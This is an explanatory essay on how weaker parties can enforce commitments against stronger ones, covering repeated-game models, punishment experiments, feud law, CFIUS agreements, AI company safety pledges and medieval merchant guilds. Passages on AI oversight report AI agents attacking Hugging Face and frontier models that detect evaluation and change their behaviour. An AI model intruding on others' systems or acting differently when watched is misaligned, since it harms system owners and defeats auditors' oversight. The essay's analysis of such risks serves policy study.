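# Enforcing commitments against a much more powerful party

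## Why the sanctions that work between equals fail against a stronger party

Enforcing a commitment against a more powerful party means making a promise or rule hold when whoever accepted it has more money, force or staying power than those who rely on it. The problem arises, for example, when an employer withholds a day labourer's wages, a medieval ruler robs the foreign merchants he invited, or a large state stops observing its treaty with a small one. It also arises when companies that develop artificial intelligence publish safety promises that competition may later tempt them to drop. Equals usually respond to a broken commitment by retaliating or threatening to. That threat often does little to deter a much stronger party, and what the weaker side can do instead depends on why the threat fails.

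A commitment is a promise or rule that a party has accepted and may later gain by breaking. A breach is any act or omission that breaks it. The stronger party is the one that owes performance, and the weaker party is the one that relies on it. Enforcement is anything that makes keeping the commitment the stronger party's better choice, or imposes a loss on it for a breach. Enforcement is private when victims or other private parties start the process and bear its cost, and public when a state body such as an attorney general or a regulator does. The line between the two has moved over time. The economist David Friedman, in *Feud Law*, describes Anglo-Saxon law before its last century as essentially a private system with a king on top. The king claimed that some offences also broke his peace, so the offender owed damages to him as well as to the victim. This exception grew until every crime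 became an offence against the crown.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, analysed agreements in which no third party decides whether a violation took place, assesses the damage or imposes a penalty. Each party decides alone whether to continue, and stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. In a 1987 chapter of the same title, Telser adds that the victim's only recourse is to end the agreement, which the victim can do only after discovering the violation. The strength of the sanction therefore depends on how much the violator would lose if the agreement ended.

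Economists usually analyze this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the standard payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. In a single play, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Agreeing beforehand to cooperate does not help, because, as FAO's *The role of decentralized punishment* points out, both players still have an incentive to break a non-binding agreement. Repetition changes the incentives, because a player who defects in one round can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

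Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values the next period's gain relative to the same gain now. A player who keeps the agreement receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who cheats receives T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

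R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

and this rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in every later period. S does not appear because the victim's loss does not affect the cheater's payoff.

Suppose two equal parties each get 5 from breaking an agreement while the other keeps it (T), 3 while both keep it (R), and 1 once it ends (P). If one party is much stronger and loses little when the agreement ends, its T and R could be the same but its P could be 2.9.

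| | Equals | Stronger party that barely misses the weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating once (T − R) | 2 | 2 |
| Loss in each later period (R − P) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Lowest discount factor at which cooperation holds | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/2.1 ≈ 0.95 |
| Highest interest rate per period at which cooperation holds | 100% | 5% |

The last row restates the threshold with δ = 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate at which the party discounts future gains. If a period is a year, an equal would gain from cheating only if it discounted the future at more than 100% a year. The stronger party would gain at any discount rate above 5%. Since 5% is an ordinary cost of capital, the stronger party need not be reckless or short-sighted to cheat. The same threshold applies to a party that does not discount the future but thinks the relationship might end for other reasons. In that case, an equal cooperates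 unless the chance of an ending exceeds one half in each period, while the stronger party cooperates only if that chance stays below about one in twenty.

At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 to either kind of player. Cheating is worth 14 to the equal and 31.1 to the stronger party. A weak enforcer's threat to withdraw therefore falls 1.1 short of deterring the stronger party, and the enforcer needs some other way to make up the difference.

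The weaker party's patience cannot make up for the stronger party's lack of it. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, starts from the result that when players have different discount factors, grim trigger is an equilibrium if and only if each player's factor is above a threshold. With unequal payoffs the thresholds differ too, and here the weaker party may easily exceed its threshold of 0.5 while the stronger one falls short of 0.95. As the 2014 paper of the same title explains, even a player patient enough to cooperate will defect at the start if he thinks the other probably is not. A weaker party that knows the stronger one's threshold is 0.95 has good reason to suspect this.

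P stands for whatever a party can get without the agreement, and raising it makes cooperation harder in richer models as well. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied a long relationship in which one side can renege on the current terms and the other cannot. In his employment example, a worker who can take the wage and shirk will supply h hours only if δh − e(h) ≥ δv, where e(h) is the burden of the work and v is what he gets per period after a break. The better the outside option v, the less the two can agree on. Ray also found that in every efficient agreement, after some finite time, the side able to renege gets the best terms that any such agreement allows. Until then, reneging would mean losing those future gains. He cites work on foreign investment under threat of expropriation in which the payoffs move, over time, toward the party with the power to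 expropriate. Delaying the stronger party's rewards is therefore one way to hold it to an agreement, but the weaker party has to give up a lot. When the parties can transfer payoffs freely, the side able to renege eventually takes the entire surplus.

### Four causes of weakness

*Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* notes that many models of reciprocity treat the players as interchangeable, and that unequal players have drawn attention only more recently. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when returns grow in proportion to contributions, but lowers it when the group must reach a threshold to get anything. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports an experiment with such a threshold, in which unequal endowments were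 a greater obstacle than unequal productivity. These games concern contributions to a common good, whereas the inequality that matters for enforcement is in the capacity to punish. The weaker party's capacity to punish can fail in four ways.

Retaliation may hurt the stronger party too little to deter it. Ertürk (2010), in *Asymmetric Power and the Commitment Problem of the Powerful*, argues that a credible threat of punishment requires a rough balance of power, and that power lies in the ability to pick and choose. An employer with many applicants loses little when one worker walks out, and a multinational company that many developing countries are courting loses little when one of them turns it away.

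*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) recreated a version of this situation in the laboratory, with 120 people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas of fifty rounds. After each round, a player could spend one unit to fine the partner. A weak player's fine took one unit from its target and a strong player's took four. Defecting against a cooperator earned 3 units and cooperating earned 1, so a defector fined by a weak partner still came out ahead. Strong players cooperated in 78% of rounds with weak partners and in 84% with strong ones. After defecting against a cooperating weak partner, strong players returned to cooperation in 61% of cases if they were fined and in 59% if they were not. This fits the argument but supports it only weakly, because the heavy fines worked no better. Between two strong players, defectors returned to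 cooperation in 22% of cases after a fine and in 71% without one. The partner's own conduct made more difference. Defectors of all kinds switched to cooperation 48% of the time if the partner had cooperated and 10% if the partner had not. Sitting out a round, the nearest thing in the game to Telser's termination, appeared to make a defecting partner less likely to switch to cooperation.

Sanctions can also fail because ending an agreement may hurt the weaker party more than being cheated does. The prisoner's dilemma rules this out by assuming S < P, which means the victim of cheating always does better by stopping cooperation. That assumption often fails outside the model. A labourer whose employer pays four-fifths of the agreed wage may still earn more than he would with no job, so he stays, and the employer knows he will. The experiments barely test this cause of failure, since fining a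 partner cost weak and strong players the same single unit. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016), weak players were slightly less likely to fine a less cooperative partner who was strong (14% of the time) than one who was weak (19%). In the 2015 experiment the difference was reversed.

Sanctions can also fail because the target retaliates. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, put students in groups of four and gave each of them 20 units per period. Each unit paid into a common project returned 0.4 units to every member, so each member earned the most by keeping the money, although the group earned the most if everyone paid in. Members could then pay to cut one another's incomes, and targets could pay to retaliate. In the groups that changed membership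 every period, targets retaliated against a quarter of 136 punishments. By the last period, contributions averaged 3.1 units, compared with 1.8 without punishment and 9.3 in a control session where members could punish but not retaliate. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, attributes the collapse in contributions to cooperators becoming less willing to punish free riders.

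All those players were equally strong, so the risk of retaliation exists even without inequality. It is less clear whether the weak face more of it. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, which gave the same people fixed identities, the chance to retaliate did not lower cooperation, which depended instead on whether players could talk to one another. In 2015, Bone and colleagues recorded no retaliation against weak punishers, whereas strong punishers met it in between a fifth and a quarter of the cases where it was possible. This does not fit the view that the strong retaliate against whoever sanctions them. The 2016 experiment did find retaliation in every pairing, with no clear difference by strength. Its discussion also points to the stakes. The players risked a small, known sum and could not escalate, while among cleaner fish, where a larger male's aggression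 may be fatal, females never punish males. A worker who risks dismissal has more to lose than the students but less than the fish, so how far retaliation explains the failure of sanctions in real disputes depends on how much the stronger party can take away.

Finally, the weaker party may be unable to pay for retaliation even when it would work. Ertürk imagines an unskilled migrant labourer whose employer cheats him of his daily wages and who has no realistic hope of legal redress. If a court would award him 10,000 and suing would cost 3,000, he would come out 7,000 ahead, but he could not sue unless he had the 3,000 or someone advanced it to him. Ertürk suggests that the labourer enlist his kin, whose support might give him "a leg to stand on".

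It helps to distinguish the four problems because solving one may not solve another. A loan lets a plaintiff pay a lawyer, but the plaintiff is still just as exposed to dismissal. A larger boycott makes the employer feel the loss but doesn't help a worker who cannot live through a month without wages.

Ertürk argues that a stronger party can lose by being beyond punishment, because others then refuse to deal with it. His example is a medieval ruler who wants foreign merchants to come but can rob them one at a time once trade is flowing. If the merchants can credibly threaten to leave together, the ruler keeps his word, and both he and the merchants gain. Competition among the strong does not reliably produce the same restraint. Taxi drivers at a tourist airport may all know that overcharging ruins their shared reputation, but each expects the others to overcharge anyway, so an honest driver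 merely earns less. The argument is theoretical and supported by examples rather than measurements, but it explains why a stronger party might accept, in advance, a means of enforcement that it would later like to escape.

### Friedman's four requirements

Some societies have based their whole legal system on private threats. Under this system, which Friedman calls feud law, a victim threatens to harm the wrongdoer unless the wrongdoer pays compensation. Friedman lists four problems such a system must solve, and they are similar to those any weak enforcer faces.

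The threat must be more believable against a wrongdoer than against an innocent person, or it works equally well for extortion. In Iceland during the saga period, the victim first went to court. A defendant who ignored the verdict became an outlaw, whom anyone could lawfully kill and nobody could lawfully feed, shelter or defend. Friends who stood by him faced further lawsuits they would lose. The verdict itself added little force, but it took allies away from the wrongdoer and brought allies to the victim. Among the Romanichal, a Romany group in Great Britain, shared norms do this without a court, because friends back the person the norms favour and desert the other.

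The victim must also have a reason to carry out the threat, even though doing so is dangerous and the harm is already past. Friedman suggests two reasons. One is vengefulness, which deters wrongs even though acting on it looks irrational afterwards. The other is reputation, since a person who lets a wrong pass becomes a safe target. A murder victim cannot carry out a threat, so the Icelanders gave the claim for damages to his kin, who had reason to pursue it both for the money and for their own safety.

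A feud system seems most likely to fail at protecting the weak. Friedman pictures an elderly man with no allies against an aggressor who has half a dozen friends. Icelandic law let such a man transfer his claim to someone better able to press it. Under the Somali system, men formed coalitions before any wrong occurred. Every man belonged to a group whose members were entitled to a share of the damages for a wrong to any one of them, so they had a reason to collect.

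Last, the dispute must be able to end. A party that believes itself in the right will not pay, because payment looks like weakness and invites further demands. Icelanders turned to an arbitrator of high standing, since paying the amount he set brought no shame and refusing made a powerful new enemy. An outside authority can also undo a settlement. In Friedman's account of the Hatfields and McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia, the killing had stopped for five years when a new governor of Kentucky restarted it by offering rewards for the Hatfields. The governor was a friend of a lawyer who had lost a land case to the Hatfield leader.

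Friedman holds that real feud systems solved all four problems. His evidence, drawn from sagas, legal codes and anthropologists' accounts, establishes that the mechanisms existed but not how often a poor claimant collected. The old man's remedy also depends on some neighbour being strong enough to take on the aggressor and his six friends. A large company or a great power may face no such neighbour, and a weak enforcer then has to assemble the strength from several sources.

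### The order of the tasks

Allies, courts and arbitrators will act only on a breach they can recognise, so the commitment's wording must make clear what counts as one. Someone must then be able to prove that a breach occurred, because the violator faces no consequences if nobody discovers it.

Once the weaker party has proof, it can look for others whose withdrawal would hurt the stronger party. Medieval merchant guilds did this when they organised boycotts of rulers who had wronged their members. In the model, these boycotts lowered the ruler's P. If the others are too few or too frightened, the weaker party can pass the claim to someone strong enough to press it, as the old man in Iceland did.

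The stronger party has to hand over security, such as a hostage or a deposit that it forfeits on breach, before the other sanctions are needed and while it still wants the agreement. How much security the weaker party should ask for depends on how far those sanctions are likely to fall short. The size of the penalty has to be considered next, because a sum that would ruin a small trader may be less than a rich party gains by cheating once.

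The remaining check on the stronger party is internal. The model represents that party as a single player with one set of payoffs, but a company or a government consists of people, and some of them lose from the breach or have the power to refuse to carry it out.

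## Writing a commitment whose breach can be proved

An employer who promises to treat his day labourers fairly can dispute almost any complaint. If he promises to pay each of them 100 by noon on Saturday, a labourer who is still unpaid at one o'clock can show that the promise was broken. Vague wording matters less between equals, because either side can walk away if it thinks the other has broken the promise. A weaker party has to convince outsiders, and vague wording favours the side that can keep arguing for longer.

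### What a clause needs

A clause should name the party it binds, since a duty that falls on "the industry" lets each company wait for the others. It should require an act that an observer could witness, such as publishing a test result, rather than an attitude, such as taking safety seriously. It should set a threshold for how much is enough and a deadline, since without a deadline a party that has done nothing can claim that it is about to start. Someone outside the party must be able to inspect a record of what it did. The clause also needs a rule on who may change it, or the party can rewrite its promise when it is about to break it.

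The threshold that determines when a commitment applies is often the hardest part to write. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House covering models "overall more powerful" than any then released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the baseline to the most advanced model that each company had itself produced (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company well behind the leaders could have improved its models for years without reaching the July threshold, whereas each improvement would count under the September wording. Neither version includes a way to measure overall power, so a company could still dispute whether a model was covered.

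### The test for foreign-investment agreements

US law already has a test for promises of this kind. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments that may threaten national security and can require the companies to accept an agreement that reduces the risk. It must first determine that other laws are inadequate, that the agreement's measures will resolve the risk, and that they are reasonably calculated to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

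An agreement is effective if keeping it would remove the danger. It is verifiable if someone can tell whether the company complied, and monitorable if someone can keep checking for as long as it lasts. It is enforceable if the government can make a violation costly. An agreement can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a company's promise to publish its safety policy every January is easy to verify but does little good if the policy is empty.

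The US Department of Justice, which applies the same test, asks about the motive for the transaction and the parties' incentives. It also refuses to enter an agreement if it has reason to believe the other party will violate the terms. A weak enforcer seldom has that choice. CFIUS has leverage because the companies want a transaction that the government can block. According to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*, a legal guide, a company that violates a material provision may owe $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and CFIUS may reopen its review and recommend that the president force a sale.

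Even with those powers, CFIUS needs a documented process for enforcement and staff for monitoring. In 2024 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that CFIUS had no documented committee-wide process for deciding on enforcement actions. Officials told GAO that this had made it harder to respond to some violations. In 2023 a Treasury official promised companies more site visits, and a year later he said that the department had nearly doubled its monitoring team (MLex, 2026).

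CFIUS agreements are not always precise. *Common Causes of CFIUS Agreement Non-Compliance and Enforcement Risk*, by the consultancy Ankura, notes that drafters sometimes choose a phrase such as "industry standard" on purpose, so that a company can pick a recognised standard that suits its operations. This flexibility makes sense in a field where a fixed technical requirement may be obsolete within a year. But a procedure for updating the requirement could also provide flexibility, while giving the parties a definite rule at any given time.

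### The White House Accord, line by line

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Two days after the signing, Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS, applied CFIUS's test to the accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

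Martin's main complaint about the wording is that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers of controls. He writes that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could prove a statement containing them false. A company that has implemented nothing can still believe that it should. He would use "will" or "shall" instead, and he finds "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

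The text is a little firmer than that contrast suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing sentence in which the companies call the controls and audits critical and say they "are committed to doing this". Whether anyone could prove a breach therefore depends on what "this" requires.

| Line of the Accord | What an outsider could verify | Who would monitor it |
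|---|---|---|
| Every company is responsible for developing its technology safely | Nothing, since the line names no act | Nobody |
| "Robust internal controls" to monitor models and keep them from hacking | At most, that some controls exist | The company |
| An internal team to check the controls and fix faults | That the team exists, if the company reveals it | The company |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | That the company has hired one, if it reveals this | The auditor, which reports to the company's board |
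| An independent board committee to oversee all this | That the committee exists, if the company reveals it | The board |
| The companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards | That meetings take place, though at no set interval | The other signatories |
| It "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time | Nothing | Nobody |

The Accord's effectiveness is doubtful, and better wording would not fix the problem. Martin calls some of its ideas promising but argues that a company will move money from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as it would if spent on capability. He notes that Anthropic reportedly had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position has little money to spare for work that does not bring in revenue.

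*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). A company can police a rival only if it can see what the rival does internally, and the Accord does not give companies that access.

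It is also unclear who owes the duties. The Accord has six signatories but is written for everyone "training and deploying" frontier models (the most capable ones), according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Many more companies deploy such models than train them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting and did not sign. Crowell & Moring also report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development, so even the one clear promise, to hold meetings, may be legally risky.

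Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, objects in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the Accord leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and provides no way to measure them. The promise on hacking shows why such definitions matter. Signatories promise controls meant "to ensure" that models do not hack "in unintended ways", and a company could argue that this covers the controls but not the result. Earlier in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Had the Accord been in force, OpenAI could have answered that it had robust controls and that they failed this time. A company that had deliberately set a model a hacking exercise could also dispute whose intention counts.

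The Accord's defenders see it as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, and the companies agreed to work on those standards together. Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Both descriptions can be accurate, but until the companies write the standards, an outsider has nothing to compare their conduct with.

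### One clause rewritten

The line on external auditors needs the fewest changes. As signed, it has each company work with an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls operate as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A version that an outsider could test might read as follows, with dates and figures chosen only for illustration:

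> By 31 March 2027, and every six months after that, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI will each give an auditor approved by the Department of Commerce the complete logs of every test and training run in which a model could reach the internet. Within 60 days the auditor will publish how many times a model entered a computer system without the owner's permission, and how many of these entries the company reported to the owner within 72 hours. A company breaches this clause if it misses a delivery date, withholds a log, or fails to report an entry to the owner within 72 hours after it happens. A company may change this clause only with the Department's published consent and 180 days' notice.

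Under this wording, nobody has to decide whether the controls were robust. According to OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI would have missed the 72-hour limit by several days.

A company would object that it cannot report what it does not know. The drafter could start the reporting period when the company discovers the entry, but then a company that looked less carefully would have fewer entries to report. Starting it from the entry itself is harsher and gives the company a reason to look. Both versions are still weak because the company keeps the logs, and the auditor has to find out whether they are complete. The clause also has no penalty, and a company that can refuse to sign it may well do so.

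### Scoring companies on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues had to do a similar rewriting after the fact to assess whether the companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They found no criteria in the text for deciding when a company had done enough, so they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each, and took the wording from the commitments themselves. For instance, the commitment on research into societal risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children.

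They scored all 16 signatories on each indicator, making 480 judgements in total. A company scored 1 if its own public documents, gathered up to 31 December 2024, were enough to show that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Six of the eight commitments had at least one company scoring 100%, and five had at least one scoring zero.

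Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a model. The average was 17%, or about eight of a possible 48 points (three indicators for each of 16 companies). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points. The other eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero.

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work but published no evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything. A company may have good reason not to publish details of its weight security, since they could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero also largely do not develop models, so the commitment was a poor fit for them. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of breach, and better evidence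 that the public cannot tell whether the companies kept the promise.

On a yes-or-no indicator, a company can score 1 for taking some steps to protect children while still doing far too little. The study also could not establish whether companies did anything they would not have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show completion, fit the kind of company making them, and require companies to disclose what they did about each one, for example in a report six months after signing.

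### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

A clearly worded commitment does not help if the stronger party can withdraw it. Anthropic wrote its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In earlier versions, it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

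The headline gives the motive as avoiding delay, and the new condition suggests the reasoning: if a company stops while a close rival continues, it loses its position and the rival builds the dangerous model anyway. This argument is serious because a company will probably break a promise that would put it out of business, and those who relied on the promise may then be worse off than if they had known it wouldn't be kept.

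The objection is that the old pledge mattered most when rivals were close, because a company then gains most by carrying on without safeguards. The new version lapses in that situation. "Significant lead" is also hard for an outsider to measure, and the company has an interest in the answer. NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* mentions the overhaul in a broader criticism of relying on industry-led standards, which could disappear "at the whim" of a few chief executives. It warns of commitments that disappear quietly, but Anthropic's revision was public, so it shows the power to revise but not secrecy.

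After Anthropic replaced the pledge, its policy no longer prohibited training a model without adequate safeguards when a rival was close behind. Critics could say that the company had gone back on its word, but they could not point to a broken rule. A clause that required a year's notice of any change, or kept the old terms for models already in training, would have given others time to respond. Requiring an outsider's consent to changes would be stronger, if the outsider is willing to refuse. A company under a CFIUS agreement must ask the government before changing the terms, but MLex quotes an invitation to companies not to be shy about asking it to amend or end them.

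### Finding out about a breach

A sanction deters less when the breach may go undiscovered. If the chance of discovery is q, the cheater's expected loss in each later period falls from R − P to q(R − P), which at an interest rate of r is worth q(R − P)/r today. Keeping the agreement pays as long as this at least matches the one-off gain, T − R, which means

r ≤ q(R − P)/(T − R).

In the earlier example, if others discover only one breach in ten, the highest interest rate at which cooperation holds falls from 100% to 10% for a party of equal power and from 5% to 0.5% for the stronger party. Doubling the chance of discovery deters as much as doubling the loss that follows discovery, and may be easier for a weak enforcer who cannot increase the loss.

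Self-reporting can draw on the most evidence, because the company holds the logs, the test results and the minutes of its meetings. It also requires nothing from outsiders. But a company in breach has a reason to leave things out, and it may not know about the breach. The victim of the Hugging Face attack disclosed it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

Employees can see things that never appear in a report, such as a manager's decision to shorten a test, but speaking out often means losing their jobs. Nautilus describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit to air his concerns about AI and set off a wave of public warnings in September 2026. His post was a general warning. To prove a particular breach, a whistleblower needs documents and a clear rule to compare them with. If a company promised a two-week test, an employee can prove a breach by showing that the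 test lasted two days. The same evidence would not settle whether the company had broken a promise of "robust controls".

Outside auditors can examine confidential material that a company could not safely publish, and they have the expertise to interpret it. But they see only what their contract allows, usually for a limited time. Since the Accord has no government-appointed auditor, each company would presumably choose and pay its own, and an auditor who depends on a client for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. According to Crowell & Moring, California has adopted a process for validating AI auditors. This may make auditors more competent and perhaps more independent.

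Access alone may not be enough, however. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares frontier models with an older program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Trade secrecy kept outsiders from checking that program, so disclosure could have solved the problem. Recent frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training logs does not resolve this. An auditor may therefore report honestly on a model's behaviour during the audit and still miss how it behaves in use.

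Embedded evaluators work inside the company all the time. They can watch a model during training and in ordinary use, and can notice when the company changes or drops a test, which an auditor who arrives twice a year may never learn. But they may come to depend on the company for information and possibly for pay, and if the company employs them, it can also dismiss them. Having a public body pay the evaluators from a fee charged to all developers would avoid that, but requires a public body willing to do it.

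CFIUS offers a working precedent for embedded evaluators. It often requires a company to appoint a security officer, and sometimes a security director or board observer, to oversee compliance from inside. They must be available to meet the government without anyone else from the company present, act in what they reasonably believe to be the national security interest, and promptly report any conflict with their other positions in the company. An embedded evaluator without similar duties to someone outside would see a great deal but might have nobody to report it to.

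In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation requiring third-party audits and permanent embedded evaluators at every US frontier company. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, according to the news agency ANI's September 2026 report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which doesn't commit xAI to anything.

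The Accord that all three companies signed about two weeks later is weaker on this point. It has each company work with an external "auditor or evaluator", so a company could comply by hiring a firm for an occasional review, and none of its four layers gives an evaluator a permanent place inside a company. The separate pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI still stand, but as Nautilus and ANI report them, they include no named evaluator, no terms of access and no starting date, so neither company can yet be late.

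## Getting many weak parties to retaliate together

A labourer who can prove that his employer withheld his wages can still withdraw only his own labour, which the employer may not miss. If every labourer in the district walks out over his wages, the employer loses his harvest. This is collective retaliation, in which many parties withdraw or punish in response to a breach against any one of them. It does not require a court or an army, but each participant gives up income over someone else's injury, and the employer can offer any of them a good wage to come back.

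Economists have worked out the problem most fully for medieval Europe, where a ruler who had promised foreign merchants safety could later rob them or let his subjects rob them. In 1283 Edward I of England acknowledged that poor protection was keeping merchants away and that this harmed the whole kingdom. Merchants could seldom respond with force, because fortifications gave defenders the advantage. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds emerged to make the ruler's promise believable. They use "guild" to mean any body that regulated the merchants of a town or group of towns and acted for them abroad. Greif restated the model, with more of the history, in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter of his 2006 book.

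### Separate boycotts

The model has one city and many identical merchants, who decide in each period whether to bring their goods. If x merchants come, their trade has a total value of f(x). This value rises with the number of merchants up to x*, which Greif and colleagues call the efficient volume of trade. Beyond x*, another merchant would only take business from the others. The city charges a toll τ on each unit of value and spends c per unit on protecting the merchants, so an honest city earns (τ − c)f(x) per period. Each merchant has costs of κ per unit of value and earns (1 − τ − κ)f(x)/x if the city protects him. A merchant the city cheats pays the toll and his costs and receives nothing.

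The city can protect some merchants and cheat others. If it cheats a share ε of them, it saves εcf(x) at once. Suppose that only the victims stay away afterwards. The city then loses the income from their trade in every later period. To value that loss today, multiply it by γ = δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Cheating does not pay if

εcf(x) ≤ γ(τ − c)[f(x) − f((1 − ε)x)].

At the efficient volume, this condition fails whenever ε is small, so the city gains by cheating a few merchants, however patient it is. The last few merchants add almost nothing to the total value of trade, so the bracket is close to zero, but the saving on the left is not.

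Suppose merchants are counted in thousands and f(x) = 2x − x², so the value of trade peaks at 1 when there are a thousand merchants (x = 1). The toll is 0.15, the cost of protection is 0.10 and the discount factor is 0.8, which makes γ equal to 4. An honest city earns 0.05 per period. Cheating 100 merchants saves it 0.01. The other 900 still trade goods worth 0.99, so losing the 100 victims costs the city only 0.002 in present value.

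It could then cheat a few more. As their number falls, each remaining merchant is worth more to the city, and eventually cheating stops paying. This happens when

cf(x) ≤ γ(τ − c)xf′(x),

where f′(x) is the value that one more merchant adds. In the example, the condition holds up to x = 2/3, or about 667 merchants. Separate boycotts can therefore protect that many, and they carry on eight-ninths of the most valuable trade the city could have.

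Word of mouth helps, but only partly. Suppose each victim has four friends who hear what happened and stay away too. Greif and colleagues show that the city still cannot credibly commit to protecting merchants at the efficient volume of trade, because a few victims have only a few friends. In the example, cheating ten merchants saves the city 0.0010 and drives away fifty, whose absence costs it 0.0005. But word of mouth raises the number of merchants the city can credibly protect from 667 to about 947. The proof shows that informal news leaves a gap for a guild to fill, though the gap is small in this example. It would be larger if news travelled slowly or merchants disagreed about what counted as cheating, both of which were common in medieval trade.

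### A full embargo

A guild that hears of the abuse can tell every merchant. In the model, it announces an embargo with a probability at least as high as the share of merchants the city cheated, and all merchants then stay away for good. If the city cheats everyone, it saves cf(x*) and loses γ(τ − c)f(x*), so it keeps its promise if

c ≤ γ(τ − c).

The same condition covers smaller abuses, because cheating a tenth of the merchants saves the city a tenth as much as cheating all of them and brings on the embargo at least one time in ten. The deterrent now depends on how much the city earns from the average merchant, whereas under separate boycotts the city risks only what the last merchant brings in.

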